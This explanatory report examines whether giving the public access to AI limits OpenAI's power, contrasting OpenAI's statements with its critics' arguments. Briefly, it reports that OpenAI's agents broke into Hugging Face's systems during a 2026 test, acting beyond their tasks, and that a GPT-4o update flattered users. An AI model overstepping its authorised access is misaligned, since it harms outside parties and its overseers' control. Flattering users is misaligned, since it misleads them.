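# Does giving everyone access to AI limit the power of the company that makes it?

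## What it means to have access to an AI model

Access to an AI model means being able to use it on the terms its supplier sets. A model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that answers questions, writes text and code, and carries out tasks. What it does depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Most people who use AI don't have them and instead use a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers, through an app or another company's software.

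OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, presents wide access as one of several ways to keep the power of AI from concentrating in a few hands. It also releases successive models early so that it and society can learn from each one, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Critics answer that this spreads the use of AI but leaves the company in control. Control here means deciding what to train, how a model behaves, who may use it and when to withdraw it.

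OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, OpenAI Group, and appoints all its directors, although it took only 26% of the shares in the reorganisation of October 2025. Microsoft held about 27%. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions, advertising inside ChatGPT, and access to its models for other firms' software. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, the vast majority of whom pay nothing, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push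 to Increase Revenue* (2026).

### From a chat app to a rival model

Developers can give outsiders different degrees of access to a model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models with every component public, and described a tension between concentrating power and limiting risk. The table of release options in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, follows much the same order and adds a level for fine-tuning. Both scales end at full publication, but a scale for judging power needs a further level, the compute (computing capacity) to train a rival, because someone can have every published file and still lack the machines to build a comparable model.

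Suppose a small family practice in the United States wants a model to read its doctors' notes during a visit and warn them of likely mistakes. The lowest step of access is the chat app, where a doctor opens ChatGPT, describes the case and reads the reply. This takes no technical skill and may cost nothing. But OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users in most of the world outside Europe, forbid using output about a person to make medical decisions about that person, so using the app to catch doctors' mistakes would break the terms. OpenAI may suspend an account if it determines that the user has broken its rules, that the law requires suspension, or that the use could harm the company or anyone else.

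The practice also needs OpenAI's consent before it can enter a real patient's details. Under OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), named after the American health privacy law, a customer may not use OpenAI's services with protected health information without a signed healthcare agreement. With an agreement, the practice can choose among the products in OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*, including ChatGPT for Clinicians and a version of the API.

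An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software call a hosted model directly and pay by use. The practice's record system could now send each note to the model without anyone opening an app. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has built such a tool on an OpenAI model. When a clinician finishes typing in certain fields of the record, such as the diagnosis, the tool returns a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician has to acknowledge a red one before going on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The effect on patients' recovery is less clear. In follow-up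 calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Several of the study's authors work for OpenAI. Still, the result suggests that a clinic can gain a good deal from a model it does not control.

The supplier can still take the model away at this step. Penda ran its tool on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's retirement schedule, the company gave notice on 14 October 2026 that the remaining versions of GPT-4o would stop answering through the standard API on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models is six, barring safety or compliance concerns. Penda designed its tool so that any model could take GPT-4o's place, but switching still takes work. Penda's staff found that the tool's usefulness depended heavily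 on the thresholds for its warnings, which they set mainly through the wording of the instructions to the model, so a new model could well need new wording. Some customers may be able to keep a retired model running by arranging dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales team, but a small practice is unlikely to be among them.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a customer's own examples. The practice might supply several hundred notes that its senior doctor has corrected, and receive a version of the model that follows the house style and catches the mistakes its doctors tend to make. But the altered weights stay on the supplier's servers, and OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions when it shuts down the model they are based on. OpenAI is also closing the service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, still gave GPT-5 as its example of this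 level of access. On 7 May OpenAI stopped offering self-service fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on 6 January 2027 its remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs. Penda had avoided this kind of dependence. Korom and colleagues explain that its clinics relied on written instructions to a general model because instructions are easy to transfer from one model to another.

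The practice has much more control with an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anyone may download. OpenAI published two in August 2025. The practice can run such a model on a machine in its own building, keep patient records there, fine-tune the model without asking permission and use the same version for years. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) counts this stability among the main benefits of running a model locally. It also reports that, at early-2025 prices, the graphics processors to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, cost at least $200,000 in a compressed form and $300,000 at full precision, before servers and electricity. Smaller models can run on a personal computer. The practice could avoid the upfront cost by renting processors in the cloud, but the cloud company could then raise the price or close the account, as OpenAI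 could.

A developer is unlikely to be able to recall a model's weights once they are out. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers and others it approved, and a week later somebody leaked them to the public. A developer can still decline to publish its next model, or publish one much weaker than its best. A downloaded copy stays as good as it was on the day of the download, while hosted models improve.

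Developers who release a model's weights usually don't publish its training data or code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes "fully open" models, whose code, data and documentation are all public, from downloadable models, whose developers withhold some of these. The practice would have little use for a training set, but a university hospital might examine one on its behalf to see whether the model had learned from cases like those of the practice's patients. A group with enough money could try to reproduce the model and correct faults in its training.

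Money is the obstacle to the last step, creating a competing model. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to the Hindustan Times. The figure overstates what a competitor would need to spend, since the capacity also has to serve customers, but it gives an idea of the scale. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, do not stay at the frontier long. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and announced its retirement from the API ten months later. Volunteers can pool their efforts. With French government funding, more than 1,000 of them spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. A clinic can join such a project or buy from existing rivals, but it cannot create a rival itself. If it is an OpenAI customer, it also may not take the shortcut of using a model's output to develop a competing one, which OpenAI's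 *Business terms* generally prohibit.

### Four senses of democratising AI

Companies often describe wider access as "democratising" AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that the term covers four different aims. Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use, as Microsoft proposed when it promised to build AI into every application. Democratising development means letting a wider range of people help design and build AI systems. Democratising profits means spreading the money AI earns, whether through taxes, philanthropy or a "windfall clause", by which a firm would bind itself in advance to give away part of any profit above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising governance means giving a wider public influence over decisions about how AI is used, developed and shared, for example through legislation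 or citizens' assemblies.

More people can gain the ability to use and develop a model without gaining a say in how it is governed. Stability AI let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion, which could run on consumer hardware. When Google researchers published a technique for imitating a visual style but held back their code for fear of misuse, one person rebuilt it on Stable Diffusion within 11 days and released the result. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, defended the model's release by warning against a "centralised, unelected entity" controlling such powerful technology, but the company itself decided to release it. People can also benefit from a model they cannot use. A licensed laboratory might be the only user of a drug-discovery model that could also design poisons, while everyone who needs the resulting medicines gets them.

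The family practice can use the model at every level of access up to open weights, and it can do some of the development once it can fine-tune. Having the weights also gives it a form of control over its own copy. No level of access gives it a vote on what OpenAI trains next or whom OpenAI serves.

Seger and colleagues rank governance above the other three. A public with the power to decide might restrict access to AI, as it does with some medicines, and they think wide use is desirable only if the people it affects would want it. They suggest the term "broad accessibility" for people who mean only wide use. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, go further and argue that effective democratisation requires democratic governance of AI. They see early steps in public consultations that Meta and Anthropic have run. The ranking is open to dispute, since Seger and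 colleagues concede that legislatures can get bogged down and have no authority beyond their borders, and that participants in open consultations tend to be self-selected. Someone who expects little from either may reasonably prefer to give people access now. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that he wants the benefits of artificial general intelligence, access to it and its governance all to be widely shared.

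### A check on power

A check is something that lets outsiders stop, correct or replace what a company does, even against its wishes. The last condition is an old concern. James Madison, one of the framers of the American constitution, doubted that "parchment barriers", limits that exist only on paper, would hold back people determined to gain power. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), an essay he wrote in his own name while working at OpenAI, argues that power has always rested on the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that AI could let rulers do without it. He writes mainly about the state, but his reasoning is also relevant to companies. People who can refuse to cooperate have some power over a ruler or company, whether or not the ruler or company agrees to this.

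In this report, something counts as a check on the company if outsiders can use it to stop, correct or replace what the company does, and can still do so when the company objects. Other writers might draw the line elsewhere.

A free press gives people a way to influence a company that the company cannot simply take away. A newspaper that reveals a factory's spills into a river cannot shut the factory, but it gives voters, regulators and courts the information they need to act, and the company cannot stop it from publishing where the law protects it. The company may still make publishing expensive through lawsuits or withdrawn advertising, so the newspaper's ability to withstand it is a matter of degree. A shop's loyalty card offers real discounts, which may matter a lot to a family on a tight budget, but the holder cannot use it to change anything the shop does, and the shop can end the scheme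 when it likes. An angry customer can go to another shop, which may well discipline the first one, but that leverage comes from the competitor and would be the same without the card.

Some arrangements let users get a company's mistakes corrected without limiting its power. An OpenAI user who loses an account can appeal, and the appeal may get a mistaken decision reversed. But the appeal goes to OpenAI's own support team, so it works only as long as the company is willing to correct its mistakes.

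## OpenAI's case that wide access spreads power

In *Our principles* (2026), Altman wrote that power could either lie with "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, or be held by people in a decentralised way. He wrote that OpenAI thinks the decentralised future is much better and aims to get "truly general AI" to as many people as it can. Six weeks later, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", because more of the world could then help to prepare for the disruption AI brings.

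The case is strongest when the alternative is a company that keeps its best model to itself. A laboratory that built a system able to do the work of good lawyers, doctors and engineers, and used it only in its own offices, would gain an enormous advantage, and the public might not know the system existed. If the laboratory instead sold it cheaply to everyone, a patient could use it to dispute a hospital bill, a small firm could use it to bid against a large one, and a member of parliament could try it to see what it does. Altman drew much the same contrast in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Rediff's *Sam Altman on AI Democratization & Power Concerns*, he said that OpenAI would rather empower people, and accept that society would have to wrestle with the results, than "hold on all the power for ourselves".

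### The argument in five premises

OpenAI has made this case piece by piece, over several years. Its statements come to an argument with five premises:

1. AI makes the people who use it more capable, and greater capability gives them more power.
2. If many people and organisations have that power, no single one of them can dominate the rest.
3. Releasing models in steps keeps the public and its institutions close enough to the frontier to respond to each advance.
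4. Low prices and large scale bring AI to nearly everyone.
5. Open weights serve the people who need a copy of their own.

OpenAI concludes that wide access helps stop any one company, including itself, from gaining too much power. It does not claim that access alone is enough.

Evidence can test the claim that AI makes people more capable. In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman called artificial general intelligence "the biggest lever ever on human willfulness" and predicted that individuals would have more impact than ever before. The Nairobi clinics, where clinicians with an AI tool made fewer errors, offer some support for a modest version of this prediction. But OpenAI's usage figures suggest that the gains will be uneven, even among people with the same tool. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the typical "power user" of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing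 as the typical user, and says that power users can do more economically valuable work as a result.

The step from capability to power is harder to test, because it depends on what "power" means. Altman and Pachocki mostly give examples of people getting more of what they want, such as making sense of a medical bill, learning a skill or starting a small business. Some of these gains also shift power between people. A tenant who understands the law is harder for a landlord to push around. But if she learned the law from ChatGPT, she has no more power over OpenAI. A supporter could reply that OpenAI is only one of the powerful organisations in her life, and that she gains a good deal by facing her landlord, her insurer and her government on more equal terms. This seems right to me about society at large, but it does little to show that access limits the company that supplies it.

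OpenAI predicts that no single actor can dominate when many people have AI, and it bases this prediction mainly on history. Altman said in New Delhi that all his study of history suggested that concentrating AI power in one company or country would be "disastrously bad", even in the name of safety. He and Pachocki wrote that concentrated power makes societies fragile and shared power makes them more resilient, adaptable and free, but they gave no examples. A historian could test a narrower claim, such as whether countries that divide power among several institutions recover better from wars and financial crises.

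The effect of wide access also depends on how capable each person's AI is. If a thousand chess players each have a good chess program and one player has a much better one, that player will beat all the others. Numbers help when people can combine their strength, as voters and strikers do, but they help much less when the best system wins outright. Nobody knows yet which of these cases AI will resemble, so the prediction depends heavily on the public's models staying nearly as capable as the best ones.

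This is why iterative deployment matters so much to the argument. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) gives OpenAI's fullest reasons for it. A gradual transition, OpenAI wrote, gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It also lets people work out together what they want while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI wanted to learn from a tight loop of release, observation and correction too, because, it wrote, most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it still describes its approach to safety as learning from real-world deployment rather than from theory alone.

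Outsiders could test this by measuring how long OpenAI holds a model before the public can use it, and whether lawmakers, schools and hospitals change anything during the time that gradual release gives them. The two results might conflict. Officials might have years of experience with ChatGPT, and access to models close to the frontier, and still pass no law. Or institutions might respond well to a model they have had for two years while the company is already using something quite different.

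The strongest evidence on price is in *Three Observations*, where Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. His example was the price per token, the small chunk of text by which suppliers charge, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. His rule would have produced a fall of roughly twentyfold. But he also observed that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If both observations hold, last year's level of AI becomes cheap very quickly, while each new level costs far more to reach than the one before. Falling prices are therefore good evidence that most people will be able to afford a capable model, but weaker evidence that they will be able to afford the best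 one.

Four years after its launch, ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven of the world's people. That is extremely fast growth, but still far short of the aim of reaching nearly everyone. In *Abundant Intelligence* (September 2025), a post on his personal blog, Altman suggested that access to AI may one day count as "a fundamental human right". He also explained why he wants to build so much computing capacity. With ten gigawatts, he wrote, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or it might tutor every student on earth, and if capacity is short someone has to choose between them. This is a reasonable point about power, since a supplier with too little capacity has to decide who gets it. Adding capacity reduces that rationing, but OpenAI also controls the capacity it adds.

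The last premise, on open weights, accepts a point critics often make, that some people need more than a hosted service. In *Three Observations*, Altman expected that companies would have to give people "more control over the technology than we have historically", including by open-sourcing more. OpenAI published its two open-weight models six months later. In the summer of 2026 it joined Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia in signing an industry letter that urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). OpenAI's most powerful models remain closed. Researchers can test this premise too, by finding out who runs the open models, for what purposes, and how far those models fall short of OpenAI's closed ones.

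### From GPT-2 to the "ring of power"

OpenAI's founders worried from the start that Google would gain too much power over AI. *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT 'breaks capitalism'* (Bove, 2023) describes how Altman, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had recently bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory in London. They planned to democratise AI by continuously sharing their research, and even their patents, with the world. By early 2023, however, OpenAI was testing a paid subscription to ChatGPT, and several former employees told Fortune that they had left over changes that included less emphasis on democratising AI. Altman told Forbes that he still thought no single company should own AI and hoard its benefits, and that he was doing everything he could to keep OpenAI from becoming that company.

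In 2019 OpenAI released its text-writing model GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller versions, because its staff were unsure how the full weights would affect society. Altman wrote in April 2026 that this worry was "misplaced" but that it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which he called one of the most important things the company had figured out.

By the end of the GPT-2 release, anyone could download the whole model. OpenAI released its later frontier models through an app or an API and kept the weights. People still got successive models early, and OpenAI still learned from what they did, but the public no longer got a copy. People overestimated the danger of GPT-2, a fairly weak model, but that one case doesn't show that caution is generally a mistake. OpenAI has not concluded that it is, and wrote in 2023 that it was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI.

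In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI also wrote that "democratized access" would lead to more and better research, "decentralized power", more benefits and a wider range of people contributing ideas. It did not argue separately for the claim about power. OpenAI thought society should agree on "extremely wide bounds" for what AI may do, and that individual users should have a lot of discretion within them. It hoped the world's institutions would eventually set these bounds, and planned experiments to gather outside opinion in the meantime.

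In his February 2025 blog post *Three Observations*, Altman raised a different threat, writing that the alternative to empowering individuals was authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations through mass surveillance. He gave this as a reason to lean towards individual freedom as AGI came closer, while accepting that some safety limits would be unpopular. *The Gentle Singularity*, which he posted that June, proposed first solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act reliably towards what people really want over the long term. The next aim would be to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He did not say who should hold the strongest systems until someone solves alignment. If that takes years, and companies build very capable systems in the meantime, the period before wide distribution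 may matter more for the concentration of power than the period after it.

He was blunter in New Delhi a year after *Three Observations*. He said that "heavily" democratising AI was the only path forward, even if it came with downsides, and that OpenAI would let people do things with the technology that "we ourselves might not like". He added that this did not rule out starting conservatively.

In April 2026 somebody reportedly threw an incendiary device at Altman's house. He responded with a blog post about why people in the AI industry behave as they do. PC Gamer's *Sam Altman calls himself 'a flawed person'* (2026) quotes him as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". In *The Lord of the Rings*, the ring lets its owner dominate others and corrupts almost everyone who touches it. Altman used it to mean the ambition to be the one who controls AGI,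 rather than AGI itself. The only solution he could think of was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

According to Infobae, an Argentine news site that printed long passages of the post in Spanish, he saw two obvious ways to do this: empowering individuals and making sure the democratic system stays in control. He also thought it essential that the democratic process carry more weight than companies, even if it is slower and messier than they would like. OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power". PC Gamer questioned why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder. Companies ordinarily have some say in the rules for their own products, so the harder question is how much weight OpenAI's voice should have.

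OpenAI published *Our principles* later the same month, with "Democratization" as the first of five principles. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets it as a change of emphasis from the company's 2018 charter, with less about AGI and more about power.

### Electricity, liberty and competition

*Built for broad benefit*, which also circulated as *Built to benefit everyone*, came out on 8 June 2026 and rests on a comparison between AI and electricity. Altman and Pachocki describe power lines reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. People who had hauled water, washed clothes by hand and ended much of their day at sunset now had light at night, electric pumps, refrigerators and radio. They write that many of the benefits arrived "unevenly", but that ordinary life changed as access spread, and that the most important changes came from what people chose to do with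 electricity. They want AI to be available to everyone, as much as they need, and one of OpenAI's three main goals is to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

The comparison works well for the claims about capability and reach but much less well for domination, because a household with electric light has no say in how the power company runs. Another of the three goals is to build an automated AI researcher, and Altman and Pachocki thought that AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Someone with a personal AGI would not necessarily have access to anything comparable.

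Over the summer, Altman described the fight of the moment on the podcast *Relentless* as "AI authoritarianism or liberty", and said that every time humanity had traded liberty for safety it had been "a long-term net loss". The second claim is far too strong, and his essay with Pachocki two months earlier contains counterexamples. They explained that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around them, including traffic laws and driving licences. Both restrict drivers to make the roads safer, and hardly anyone regards them as a loss. A weaker claim, that people who hold power often exaggerate threats to keep it, would be easier to defend.

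Altman made a better argument to the podcaster David Senra in August. He worries that AI could escape human control, but also about what people might do out of fear that it will. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* that Altman thinks people who feel a need to protect the world may be willing to give up a lot of liberty, and so help to bring about the concentration of control he fears. Wheatley took this as a jab at Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Altman said he preferred for "people to deeply control the future" as society and the models evolve together. He also admitted to Senra that the economic effects had been slower than he expected. He still predicts the greatest boom in small businesses ever seen, but when GPT-4 came out in 2023 he thought disruption would follow very quickly. This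 is a small piece of evidence about the first premise, because over three years wide access to a capable model changed the economy less than the head of the company that sells it had predicted.

In October, Altman told OpenAI's employees about three ways the industry might manage superintelligence, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* (2026). In one of them, a single company gets so far ahead that it can stop everyone else from continuing. He clearly opposed this outcome, according to Huxiu's summary of that report, *Sam Altman Discusses Three Paths to Governing Superintelligence* (2026, in Chinese). He also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind while it waited for others to agree on a slower pace. The two positions are compatible if several companies stay close together at the front. But a company that expects to lose influence when it falls behind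 has a strong reason to keep getting ahead, even if it opposes one company winning.

OpenAI's earlier statements mostly relied on users, who would each hold a little of the power that AI brings. Its essay of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company, puts much more weight on rivals. OpenAI wrote that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". It wants many companies to succeed rather than "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". A customer of OpenAI benefits from having another good supplier available even if she never uses it, because OpenAI then has a reason to work to keep her. Whether competition has this effect depends on how many companies can supply comparable models, how easily customers can switch, and whether the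 companies change course when customers do.

In the same essay, OpenAI says it now wants evolving "limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", because something far beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if its makers have aligned it perfectly. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, together with other tests. At the first threshold, it would mainly check whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, since models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

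It is unusual for a company to propose a limit on its own main product, and OpenAI gave some evidence that it was serious. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it decided to publish its own perplexity figures over time. Altman wrote in a post accompanying the essay that this was "not a natural position for me", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Still, the proposal adds a condition to the argument for wide access. If everybody is to share in superintelligence, but it should not get too far ahead of people, someone has to decide how far is too far. OpenAI says society must decide, using shared standards, and that applying them will inevitably take some judgement. If the companies exercise that judgement, they will have a great deal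 of control over what everyone else can use.

### What OpenAI concedes

OpenAI's stated view, like that of its critics, is that access to ChatGPT is no substitute for a say in how OpenAI behaves. In *Our principles*, Altman wrote that "in addition to giving everyone access to AI", society needs to make key decisions about AI through democratic processes, so that they are "not just made by AI labs". OpenAI had already written in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the most powerful systems, and decisions about deploying them, must have strong public oversight. That year it also said it was important for companies like itself to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. OpenAI and its critics disagree about how much access does to spread power, and whether key decisions about AI are actually being made democratically.

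OpenAI also reserves the right to narrow access. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of risks and benefits shifted, for example because a model would help malicious people or speed up an unsafe race. Altman repeated the point in 2026, when he wrote that he could imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to trade some empowerment for more resilience. These conditions are sensible, but they mean that people may lose access to the most capable AI when it gives its owners the most power. In both passages, OpenAI itself would make the change.

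OpenAI also doesn't think that technology spreads power by itself. Altman conceded in *Three Observations* that technological progress doesn't guarantee more equality, and that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". Economic forces may well push towards concentration. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a personal blog post that an AI safety researcher wrote after a discussion with Altman, makes this point by comparing today with the 1970s. Hobbyists then hoped that computers would take power away from large institutions, with some reason, because computers were becoming small and cheap enough for people to own. Today's AI improves mainly by using more computing power, data and energy, in ever larger data centres. The researcher fears that concentration may be the default path. He thinks that people can still choose otherwise, but only if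 they make the distribution of power part of how they build AI from the beginning, and he doubts that centralised means can bring about a decentralised future.

Dean Ball has given the most careful version of the argument from inside the company. Ball (2026) wrote *Introducing Intelligence Age* in his own name on OpenAI's website, as the first post of a blog by its Strategic Futures team. His version differs from the five premises because he thinks the answer is probably not "the most radical decentralization of power imaginable". The American founders didn't aim for that either. They took their images from Newton's physics, in which bodies of very different sizes hold one another in orbit. They accepted that some people and institutions would have more power than others, and tried to set those powers against one another so that none could dominate.

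Ball writes that individuals would have too much power if any malicious person could easily harm thousands or millions of people, and too little if they lacked "broad access and control" over nearly every part of the tools through which they exercise their freedom. He adds that some dangers don't come from malicious people. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ball takes the incident to show that agents can act beyond their assigned tasks and build on one another's discoveries in ways that nobody authorised. Giving more people such agents would not obviously help, and he writes that pretending decentralisation solves every problem means ignoring risks that are already clear.

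On Ball's argument, a billion people with AI are a safeguard only if they can push back, separately or together, against whoever is strongest, whereas on the simpler argument their number is enough. He also wants people to have control as well as access, and ChatGPT gives its users access but leaves control with OpenAI. Ball doesn't discuss whether OpenAI's products meet his standard. He sets out some principles for reaching it, among them that law should where possible empower individuals and small organisations rather than centralise power, and that collective action against the few serious risks should be as narrow as possible. He admits that his principles are in tension with one another, and that his team has many more questions than answers.

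## The critics' case that use spreads while control stays

Many of OpenAI's critics accept that many people can now use very good AI. Their objection starts where Ball's argument stopped, with the difference between using a model and controlling it. They argue that power over AI lies in deciding what to train, what to withhold, what to charge and how a model behaves by default, and that users decide none of these things. Each new user also brings the company revenue, data and political weight, so wide use can add to the power that OpenAI expects it to limit.

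The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that opposes the concentration of power in the technology industry, comes closest to making the whole argument. In the institute's report *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) set aside whether ChatGPT is useful and ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power", which they tie to Microsoft's, is good for society. They think AI tends to centralise power, whatever its makers say about democratising it, because it depends on amounts of data and computing that only a few companies can gather.

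### Who makes the decisions

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Many users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had influenced the change without choosing it or even knowing about it. The episode is fairly reassuring about OpenAI's willingness to listen. It also shows how much power a supplier has over defaults, since OpenAI changed how an assistant talked to hundreds of millions of people and then decided whether to change it back.

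Critics can also point to a plan Altman made before OpenAI existed. *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his proposal to use the technology "for the good of the world" and, where it wasn't obvious how, to let "the five of us" decide. His email, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, proposed Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman as the five, though Salvaggio took them to be OpenAI's first leaders. OpenAI never adopted that board, and an eleven-year-old plan is weak evidence of how the company works now. But in the same email Altman gave the project's aim as individual empowerment, so he evidently saw no conflict between empowering everyone and having five people decide the hard cases.

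A supporter of OpenAI can answer that users make the decision that matters most to them, which is what to use the model for. A teacher who plans her lessons with ChatGPT still chooses what to teach. Critics tend to pass over this real freedom quickly, but the company sets its limits, and *Our principles* doesn't offer users much power over them. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out that Altman's two futures, with power held by a few companies or by people, left out a third with many competing suppliers. Without the third, OpenAI could stay at the centre and still present itself as a force for decentralisation. That criticism was fair in April 2026, but it has been weaker since November, when OpenAI wrote that it wants many companies to succeed.

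Publishing models would not satisfy all of the critics either. Widder, Whittaker and Myers West (2024), in the *Nature* paper *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, granted that outsiders can inspect, reuse and extend the most open models. They argued that openness alone leaves power as concentrated as before, because only a few companies have the computing, data and labour to build large models and the means to sell them widely. Outsiders who improve an open model may also be doing free work for the company that released it. In an earlier version, *Open (for Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and Myers West (2023) wrote that "open" was often closer to marketing than to a technical description. Myers West also co-wrote *Artificial Power*, so that work and the *Nature* paper are not independent of each other.

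### What each new user brings the company

For a company, giving everyone AI is largely the same as winning customers. TechRadar's *'We will learn quickly and course-correct'* argued in response to *Our principles* that distributing a technology widely usually means shipping it faster, building it into more products and reaching more users, which is also how technology companies compete.

The gain in revenue is not straightforward, because OpenAI pays for the computing behind every answer it gives a free user. Brennan and colleagues themselves wrote in mid-2025 that AI companies "bleed money for every user they gain". But they also reported that investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion after it had lost $5 billion, so users were evidently worth something to it before they paid. A large audience persuades investors to fund the next models, and OpenAI can now show that audience advertisements.

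Some of the gain from wide use goes to other companies. An AI company that rents its computing pays its cloud supplier for each answer, so Brennan and colleagues think the biggest cloud companies profit from wide use whichever model wins. By their account, Microsoft was taking 20% of OpenAI's revenue in mid-2025 and could effectively block its plan to reorganise as a for-profit business. Using ChatGPT gave its hundreds of millions of users no such veto. Before reorganising that October, OpenAI had to come to terms with Microsoft, which had contractual rights, and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had legal authority.

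Users also supply data. OpenAI may train its models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it doesn't train on those of business customers. The company can learn from a billion people's questions what they want and where its models fail, and a new competitor has no comparable data. It is hard to know how much this advantage matters. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up with far fewer users than ChatGPT, launched a model comparable to OpenAI's latest. Brennan and colleagues note a widespread belief that DeepSeek trained it partly on the output of an OpenAI model, so it may have benefited indirectly from OpenAI's data.

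The claim about political weight has support from outside the debate about AI. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued in 2020 that companies such as Amazon and Uber draw political power from the consumers who rely on them, because politicians hesitate to take away something voters like. Uber used this power in 2015, when New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to cap the number of its cars. It added a "de Blasio" view to its app, showing the long waits it said the cap would cause. The city dropped the plan, although it passed a cap three years later. TikTok had less success in March 2024, when it urged its users to ring Congress about a bill to force its sale. Their calls swamped the switchboards, but the House of Representatives passed the bill within a week by 352 votes to 65.

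The critics who write about OpenAI's lobbying describe ordinary corporate lobbying, and don't claim that the company has mobilised ChatGPT's users like this. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for frontier models, which the governor then vetoed. It also pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act, and backed an Illinois bill to protect AI companies from liability for serious harm if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. Platformer's Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, found this hard to reconcile with Altman's view that the democratic process should remain more powerful than companies.

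Salvaggio pressed the point by comparing SB 1047 with a policy paper that OpenAI published in April 2026. The bill would have required outside audits and incident reports and set up a public computing cluster. OpenAI's paper proposed auditing, incident reporting and wider access to AI. He acknowledges that OpenAI may have disliked the bill's details or thought that a state was the wrong level of government. Lobbying is a lawful part of democratic politics, as Newton partly concedes, but users help to fund it.

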